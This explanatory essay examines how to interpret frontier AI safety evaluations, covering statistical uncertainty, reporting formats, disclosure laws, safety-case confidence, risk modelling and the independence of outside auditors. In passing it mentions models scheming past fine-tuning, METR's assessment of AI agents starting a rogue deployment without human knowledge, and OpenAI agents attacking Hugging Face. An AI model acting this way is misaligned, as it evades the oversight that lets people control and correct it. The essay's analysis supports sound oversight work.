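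Whether two intervals overlap is only a rough guide to whether the models differ. A rival that scored 94 would have an interval of 88% to 97%, which overlaps slightly with 74% to 89%, yet the interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 20 points and exclude zero. Developers can also make the comparison more informative, without adding questions, by reporting which ones each model answered correctly. Suppose the rival that scored 87 got everything right that its competitor did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight, so even this pattern would be weak evidence that the rival is better.

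Intervals also matter when a score is compared with a threshold. The sample entry counts a score below 60% as strong evidence against a dangerous ability. If the test has 48 questions, a model that answers 28 correctly scores 58%, but its interval runs from 44% to 71%. The whole interval would lie below 60% only if the model answered 22 or fewer correctly, about 46%. The human baseline of 60% also has an interval, which makes a score just below it even weaker evidence. A board member who sees "58%, below our threshold of 60%" should ask how many questions the test had.

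These intervals cover only the chance variation from which questions were in the test. They leave out the effects of the test environment and of mistakes in grading. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes experiments on coding benchmarks in which the set-up of the test environment alone moved scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has also warned that models acting as judges may favour longer answers or models from their own developer, and may rate an answer safe because it includes a warning even when it also includes harmful information. Adding questions narrows the interval but does not reduce a bias that affects every answer.

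A score also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic simulates conversations in which the user gradually changes the request, and it counts a conversation as a failure if any reply is inappropriate. If a model had an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn, it would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 18% of ten-turn ones. A failure rate therefore means very little without the length of the conversations.

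An insurer cares about how severe harms are as well as how often they occur, but most safety benchmarks measure only frequency. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the benchmarks it examined reduced safety to a pass or fail and ignored severity. On such a benchmark, a model that gives two rude answers in 100 would get the same score and uncertainty interval as one that gives two usable weapon recipes in 100. The paper adds that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

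The difference between the test and real use is the hardest thing to include in an interval. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the opposite had seemed more natural to expect. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. The scores were therefore of some use to a regulator comparing two models, but an insurer would have been wrong to take the failure rate in the test as the rate in real use.

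Anthropic accepted much of this in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026). The post explains that a claim that one model is safer than the last means it scored better on tests that somebody built, and that the claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* adds that the company recommends checking automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Anthropic's post is mostly about how a model tends to behave, while STREAM is about dangerous abilities, but their advice on reporting is much the same. Yet Anthropic's own report from the same month left thezvi asking for a threshold.

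### Who ran the test, and with what access

A reader can know everything about the questions and the scoring and still not know whether the testers were free to find a problem. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, concentrate on this context. An audit card may be a separate document or a section of a model report, and it covers six features:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
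- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the result will be out of date
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had, such as time, money, computing power and a version of the model without safeguards
- how the developer chose and paid them, which the paper calls integrity
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

For each feature, auditors should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations. An expiry date or condition for the result is especially useful to someone who insures a model for a year, since the developer may retrain it or connect it to new tools in that time. STREAM has no criterion for stating when a result expires.

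Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 for comprehensive reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 0 for none. The average over all items was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), but badly on access (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15). Only three reports included anything on how the auditors were chosen and paid, and none covered it comprehensively. Average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a developer's name is not a reliable guide to how much a report contains.

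These scores, like STREAM's, measure only how thorough the reporting is. A report that admitted it had no outside review, and justified this, would earn the full 2 points for that item. The low figure for access still matters for the detection rate, because an evaluator could write "we found no evidence of danger" after two days with a version that refuses dangerous requests or after two months with an unrestricted one.

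EvalCards are instead designed to let people compare models quickly. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers and sorted the faults in evaluation reports into three kinds: missing details that prevent others from repeating a test, results that are hard to find or understand, and too little evidence for anyone to hold the developer to account. Their card is a short table of the inputs, languages, abilities and safety features that the developer tested, with a space for risk assessments by outsiders. They also want each card to come with a form for disputing a claim, the name of the team responsible for answering, and a timetable for the team's decision.

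The sample cards are useful mostly for their blank fields. The card for OLMo 2, a small open model, gives one safety score, 80.6, without a metric, and lists no outside assessment. The card for a small Qwen3 model has no safety results at all. Neither is a frontier model. Readers can easily notice a blank field, but they may never realize that a 200-page report leaves out a topic. They can't tell from a blank, however, whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and kept the result private.

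A separate project, *Evaluation Cards*, applies the same idea across the field with a tool that monitors 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. If each result pairs a different model and benchmark, the results cover less than 3% of the possible pairings. Many of the missing pairings would be pointless, such as an image test for a text-only model, but with so many missing, it is hard to check whether a developer reported only the benchmarks on which its model looked good.

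ISED's guidance is less detailed than STREAM but applies to all kinds of evaluation and evaluator. ISED asks evaluators to report the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflict of interest. The stated purpose should include the kind of user the test represents, since an attacker may rephrase a question hundreds of times while an ordinary customer asks it once. ISED describes its advice as consistent with NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's guidance on automated evaluations, and links to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such a template mainly helps readers who are comparing several developers, because each report has the same information in the same place.

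Someone who has to act on a single safety claim will find these formats most useful as lists of questions. STREAM helps most with a surprising benchmark score, and Audit Cards help most with a clean result from an outside tester. An EvalCard would show a board member in a minute that nobody had tested the model in the language the bank's customers speak.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

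Disclosure under these formats is voluntary. Three legal instruments add duties, and they differ in who gets the information.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Article 55 of the act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of the most capable models. Signatories to the code's safety chapter must give the European Commission's AI Office a full model report on each of these models. They must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They have to publish only a summary, and only if and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

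California's SB 53 puts more weight on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Summaries of the risks from using models inside the company go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so a report could comply and still fail most of STREAM's criteria.

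New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Officials learn from an incident report that a safeguard has failed, but the report doesn't help a reader interpret a pre-release test.

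Under the EU code, officials thus receive examples from each test and conditions under which the conclusion would fail. Reed and colleagues found neither in any of the three public reports. A regulator in Brussels may therefore be able to check a claim that an insurer cannot check from the public version.

### Box-ticking, misuse and contamination

With any checklist, people are tempted to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions. They ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, because "Describe how you developed the test" invites a vague paragraph. They had five people grade two reports using a draft of the checklist, then clarified its wording. Reed and colleagues still found that grading required some subjective judgement. ISED warns that rigid templates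 may encourage gaming and wants them to stay flexible, although flexibility makes reports harder to compare.

The points system also gives every criterion one point, so a developer could omit the threshold score that would rule out danger and still meet 22 of 23 criteria. A reader who wants to act on a claim should therefore check which items are missing before looking at the total. For an insurer, a missing threshold probably matters far more than a missing description of the graders.

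Developers may also object that they don't have time for reporting, since they often finish evaluations shortly before a release. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria need only a few sentences about work the evaluators have already done. This is convincing for the number of questions or runs, but less so for a human baseline, which requires recruiting people. STREAM does, however, also accept an explanation of why a baseline was not feasible.

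The objection about misuse is more serious. The questions and model answers in a weapons test can amount to instructions, and an account of how testers got past a model's safeguards shows others how to do it. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material from the public and to describe how they built and checked the dataset, possibly with harmless invented examples. It suggests three levels of detail: one for the public, a fuller one for trusted bodies such as governments, and one for the developer, who needs to know about each weakness to fix it. STREAM lets a developer keep a sensitive detail private without losing points if an independent party sees it and attests to it.

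But the danger of misuse justifies withholding only some of the information readers want. The number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the number of runs and the confidence interval would not help anyone build a weapon. Developers can publish sample questions with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done. Elicitation is harder to disclose because a full description of the prompts could help an attacker, which may be one reason none of the three reports gave one. Developers also have a commercial motive for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names computing and training information as commercially sensitive. Regulators should ask which reason applies to a redaction, because the risk of helping a competitor is a weaker reason to keep information from the public than the risk of helping an attacker.

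Publishing a test's questions can also make its later results unreliable. The questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they have seen the answers. In a test of dangerous abilities, this contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. That error is on the cautious side, although a developer might dismiss a worrying score as contamination. In a test of whether a model behaves well, contamination makes the model look safer than it is.

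Evaluators sometimes add a "canary string" to a published test, a distinctive piece of text that helps to show whether a model has trained on it. According to ISED, this is not enough, and evaluators should also keep a large share of the questions private, perhaps with an impartial third party. They can then compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 public questions and 70 of 100 private ones correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 31 points, too large a gap to attribute to chance. Either the model has seen the public questions or the private ones are harder, and evaluators can make the second explanation less likely by dividing the questions at random before publishing any.

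A developer can still publish one example question. Reed and colleagues argue that readers can learn a good deal about a private test from a single question, and that publishing one preserves most of the benefit of keeping the test private. Publishing one question from Anthropic's 33-question test on biological weapons would have exposed about 3% of the material.

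## Stating confidence in the overall risk judgement

A developer that met every STREAM criterion would still have to turn its test results into a rating, and a reader might wonder why those results mean "low" and how sure the developer is. A safety case puts this step in writing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template whose top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Narrower claims support the top claim, and evidence supports them.

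Nobody can prove the top claim, so the reader also needs to know how much confidence the argument deserves. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can have 95% confidence in the next one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecast is, and is separate from any probability the forecast itself contains.

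A developer can justify more confidence by making a weaker claim. "This model poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that probably deserves little confidence. "The yearly probability of losses above $1 billion is at most 1%" is weaker and easier to defend. A board member who hears that the developer is 95% confident should therefore ask which claim that figure applies to.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

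Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases in general. The developer breaks the top claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence, adding a side-claim to justify each step. It then searches for defeaters, which are reasons the argument may fail. Any doubts left go on a list, and somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

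A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence for the claim, such as the training error that exposed Mythos Preview's private reasoning. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, a model might fail a proxy task but still be able to cause the harm some other way.

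In the paper's hypothetical worked example, a company claims that it can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. It allows up to one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to revise the safety case, and one to shut the model down. In a side-claim, it assumes that no time passes between these stages. The seven-day limit comes from another branch of the argument, where the company claims that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of losses in the week after its detection.

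The seven-day claim has two defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. Some new attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and a company under pressure to keep its product online may not follow its own shutdown procedure. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. Assessors assign probabilities only after resolving the defeaters.

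Developers are badly placed to find defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety case), because they want to show that their system is safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people inside and outside the company read the safety case specifically to look for flaws. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

Once the argument is sound, each part gets a probability. The example has seven parts. Barrett and colleagues give the three claims that rest on evidence probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and the four side-claims 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways of combining them. The product method multiplies all seven, which gives about 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

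P(all parts hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is negative and the method reports a confidence of zero.

To reach 95% confidence overall by either method, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in a claim about the future, such as the claim that executives would switch off a product that earns money. The seven parts are also only a fragment of the full safety case.

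### Five claims at 95% each

A smaller example shows how much the relationship between the claims matters. Suppose a safety claim requires five things to be true, and a reader is 95% sure of each: the threat model is complete, the proxy tasks are valid, the elicitation was adequate, the scoring was accurate and the safeguards work as described. If the five are independent, the probability that all hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

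The reader may have no reason to think the claims are independent. Out of 100 safety cases like this one, each claim would fail in five, but the claims could fail in the same cases or in different ones.

| How the failures are related | Cases in which at least one claim fails | Confidence that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 25 | 75% |
| They are independent | About 23 | About 77% |
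| They always coincide | 5 | 95% |

If we don't know how the claims depend on each other, the probability that all of them hold is somewhere from 75% to 95%. The 75% is a safe lower bound because the chance that at least one claim fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however the claims are related. Barrett and colleagues write that this sum-of-doubts bound assumes independence, but it holds without that assumption.

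Confidence is highest when all five claims share a weakness, because the argument fails in fewer cases if its claims fail together than if they fail separately. (The shared weakness may also be a reason to trust each claim less than 95%.) Dependence has the opposite effect on safeguards or audits that back each other up, since two that miss the same cases are no better than one. The reader therefore has to work out whether the argument needs all its claims or only some of them.

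If one of the claims is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, but the model may still be harmless, so 77% confidence in the argument does not imply a 23% chance of disaster. In the first section's invented example, the yearly probability of catastrophe was 1% if the developer's process was sound and 0% to 20% if it was not. Confidence of 75% to 95% in the process then gives an overall yearly probability of roughly 0.8% to 5.8%.

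Barrett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the result, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a careless one that leaves out its assumptions. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. Neither formula raises the result when separate lines of evidence support the same claim. New kinds of attack also create a circular problem. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't predict these attacks, but to accept any doubt about the monitoring, it has to assess the risk they pose.

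Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they took their probabilities from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, in assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel's estimates were 67% for the chance that developers would be reluctant to shut a system down and 19% for the chance that a model would scheme its way past fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues value this repeatability, and on 100 past forecasting questions the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus. But all 50 "experts" were the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right about a question with no past record.

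Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to the absolute confidence figure for a whole case, and Barrett and colleagues agree. They find the method more useful for comparisons. In their example, refuting the defeater about slow detection would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the one about shutdowns would raise it only to 0.20. A regulator with time for only one question would therefore do better to ask about detection.

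### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Confidence in an argument is not much use for setting a premium, because the insurer needs to know how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to calculate this from benchmark scores. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

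expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The first three factors give the rate of harmful events in the insurer's formula from the first section, and the fourth gives the average loss per event.

The researchers first used incident data and reports from security companies and police to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They split the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at all of them. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from one of two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) or BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities).

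No data connect a score on these benchmarks to the number of successful attacks, so the estimates came from experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and task, the nine gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their answers. One attack scenario, ransomware against small businesses, required 50 such estimates from each person. A computer simulation then drew values from one expert's answers at a time, so disagreement between experts widened the final distribution instead of being averaged out.

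The experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, because covering all of them would have taken far more of their time. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists. They compared human and model estimates on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These errors multiply, so if three factors are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 37 (0.3³ = 0.027). In places, the human and model estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

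In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss. The apparent fall in the other two came partly from the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower than those in the original data and so excluded the most extreme losses. Phishing showed the largest increase, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The models also assume that attackers can bypass all of an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve theirs. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures are still more useful than a rating alone, because a critic can replace the estimate for phishing and see how the total changes.

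### What 272 experts still disagreed about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent attempt to put probabilities on AI harms, which covers far more than cybercrime. The researchers surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts divided probability among five severity levels for each of 24 risks. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy.

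The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments continued their existing practices. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Their estimate for dangerous AI capabilities without new safeguards was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and the individual experts were much further apart. If 50 of them rated this risk, its width implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and with more raters the standard deviation would be larger. Many of them must have been far from 21.5%, even after three rounds in which they could clear up misunderstandings.

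The experts were also less sure how bad the harms would be than whether harm would occur. They put substantial probability on both the middle levels of severity and the top one. Some of this spread may come from experts picturing different kinds of harm. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert thinking about money could reach $100 billion fairly easily, while one thinking about deaths would have to imagine a far worse event. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have imagined different ways of reaching them. On harm to AI systems themselves, several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view about the risk.

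The survey does not provide enough information to combine its 24 figures into the chance of at least one catastrophe. With five risks at 10% and the rest at 5%, that chance would be about 78% if the risks were independent. It could be as low as 10% if the same events caused all the catastrophes, and could approach certainty if the catastrophes never coincided. Some of the categories overlap, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as summaries of belief, not as frequencies that anyone has checked against events. An insurer could use them to decide which risks to examine first, but not to set a price.

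### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

A survey or a risk model covers only the harms on its list. Carpenter and colleagues argue that no such list for frontier AI can be complete, and they propose extending it through a process they call "dark speculation". One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have not happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The groups repeat the process, gradually adding events that no one had imagined before.

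The model for this is an exercise the US government already requires of insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had never happened, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive, the quantity of caesium and the wind direction.

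An insurer that has never paid for an AI catastrophe, and relies only on its records, would put the expected loss at zero. In an example with invented figures, its underwriters judge that one scenario would occur once in 500 years and cost $5 billion, and that another would occur once in 2,000 years and cost $40 billion. The first adds $10 million a year to the expected loss and the second adds $20 million. The $30 million total still leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of.

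The process can also calm excessive fear. If a disaster scenario requires five events, each with a 10% chance given the ones before, its probability is one in 100,000. Each added step lowers the probability of the scenario, just as it lowers confidence in a long safety argument. But the low figure applies to only one route to the disaster, and there may be many others.

The terrorism exercise supports only the part of the proposal that concerns estimating losses. Insurers estimated what they would lose in an attack they were told had happened, so they did not have to judge how likely it was. For frontier AI, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though adding details can only lower its probability. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to include many causes and possible countermeasures, but they also want the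 underwriters to work independently of the writers, which should help because an underwriter has no stake in the story. They accept that the method cannot remove deep ambiguity.

### Numbers, ranges and words

Many people who write and review safety cases distrust confidence stated as a number. In interviews with 19 practitioners, cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of it, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce varied evidence to a single figure. An earlier review of proposed methods found that some gave implausible results, and it recommended more validation before anyone relied on the methods for critical systems.

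A figure of 0.17 looks more precise than it is, because in the seven-day example it is the product of seven guesses. Some of the experts who gave Murray and colleagues their estimates also judged their own uncertainty poorly. One might expect experts to give wider ranges when they were further from the group's view, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

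Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Their own results support this. The comparison between people and Claude showed that the two disagreed mainly about quantities, not probabilities. Two reports that both said "elevated risk" would not have shown this. The expert's mistake about the starting value came to light because it was a number, and it would have stayed hidden if the value had been described in words.

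Even when a developer describes risk in words, some people still have to use numbers. An insurer that charges $2 million a year for a policy that pays out $100 million is acting as if the yearly chance of a claim is below 2%. A board member who votes yes makes a similar, unrecorded judgement.

Verbal labels are useful if they describe something that a probability leaves out, such as the strength of the knowledge behind it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies advice from risk research in other fields to tests of hiring software. An assessor might say that the chance of some error is between 25% and 50%, which is between the chance of two heads in two coin tosses and one head in one, and then label the knowledge behind that range as strong, moderate or weak. According to Wilson and colleagues, there is some consensus that this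 combination informs people better than a probability with other statements of uncertainty, although how best to communicate risk is still an open question.

A label of "weak" means that more evidence could change the risk judgement. Even a careful study may get this label, because there may be very little data on a new danger. The assessor should say which evidence is missing, because otherwise the label is as hard for a regulator to check as a rating of "low".

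Wording also affects how people interpret a number. Barrett and colleagues note that patients accept a drug more readily when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do. They recommend stating the chance of harm, so "95% confident" should come with a reminder that the argument has a one in 20 chance of being wrong. For executives, they suggest a chart that rates the evidence, the reasoning, the agreement among outside reviewers and the numerical confidence separately, so that high scores on some don't hide a low score on another.

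In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because it had become less certain. With separate labels for risk and strength of knowledge, it could have kept the risk at "very low" and lowered its rating for strength of knowledge.

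## Outside verification when details stay confidential

Even with clearer labels, readers would still have to take the developer's word for the evidence behind them. A developer that cannot publish its evidence can show it to an outside party, which can then provide an attestation, a statement that it has seen and checked the withheld details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a government AI security institute do this, and they want its statement included in the model report.

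Terms like "audit", "review" and "assessment" cover several kinds of work by outsiders, and a reader needs to know which kind a given statement is based on.

### What an outsider can check

The simplest thing an outside reviewer can do is confirm that a report is accurate. The reviewer compares the published text with the developer's records and reads what the developer blacked out, as METR did when it judged the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report. Readers then no longer have to wonder whether the developer misreported a score or removed the most damaging paragraph. However, an accurate report of a weak test would also pass this check.

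An outsider can also review whether the developer's reasoning and evidence support the rating. For its review of the pilot report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research, with an appendix on how they differed (METR, 2026). The second version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. A review like this reduces doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. It adds little new evidence, so the reviewer will probably also miss any danger that the developer's tests missed.

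Repeating a test shows whether the score depended on weak elicitation, a lenient grader or luck. METR's RE-Bench score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 was more than double the score Anthropic got, which suggests how much a repeat can change the result. Only people inside the company can repeat some tests, such as CoBench. Repeating a test also doesn't fix a poor proxy task.

Only new tests help with that problem. OpenAI describes them as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of deception, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and hacking. New tests raise the overall detection rate if they catch models that the developer's tests would pass, but their own detection rate is also unknown.

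METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined several of these services. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust against countermeasures.

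That report gives readers a single assessor's judgement of four companies, based partly on models the public could not use. Readers do not learn which company is safest, because METR tried not to invite such comparisons, so a board member choosing between two developers would need other evidence.

### How much an approval should reassure

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's process is sound. An outsider approves every sound process it sees, but also approves an unsound one with probability m. After an approval, Bayes' rule gives

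P(sound, given approval) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m) = 1 / (1 + m)

The last column of the table applies this to the invented example from the first section, where a reader with the same 50% trust in the process had a range of 0.5% to 10.5%.

| Chance that the outsider approves an unsound process (m) | Probability that an approved process is sound | Yearly probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.9% to 2.7% |
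| 0.5 | 67% | 0.7% to 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.5% to 10.0% |

An outsider's approval is almost no evidence that a process is sound if the outsider misses nine unsound processes in ten. Nobody publishes this miss rate, m, for any evaluator of frontier models, but the terms on which an evaluator worked give some idea of it.

### Access and time

In September 2026 NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The public knows about the four days because SecureBio disclosed its answers to AEF-1's questions about working conditions and conflicts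 of interest. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Outside reviewers can do little with their time unless they have the right records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, as Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps, so a statement issued after two days would have rested on an incomplete record.

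The researchers had the transcripts, but there was far too much to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the admission comes from the researchers' own report. Readers can better judge an audit of this size if they know what share of the records a person read.

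### Freedom to publish

An evaluator who finds a problem may not be free to report it. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Reuters notes that information a company considers a trade secret may also be relevant to judging a model's risk. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

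The companies had no right to approve the public version of the *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the project silently before it had approved the release of any of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a missing developer, such as xAI, declined, dropped out or was never invited. METR says it knows of no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. This statement is useful, although METR alone decided what counted as important. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

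METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the investigation at OpenAI after feedback from the company. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. Readers can probably trust the facts in such a report more than its emphasis, and a rating like "low" is mostly a matter of emphasis.

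### Money and other ties

Payment is the obvious conflict of interest, and some evaluators avoid it. METR takes no money for risk assessments, although developers give it free access to models and the associated computing. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so offending a developer would probably not threaten its finances. But it could not easily replace the access, and it has disclosed that this dependence gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

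Other evaluators have commercial ties. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and according to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

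*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between industry and auditing. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. AVERI has its own ties to the industry. The Decoder reports that employees of AI companies contributed to its first $7.5 million in funding.

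### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

A month later, six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR has the highest, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, has the lowest.

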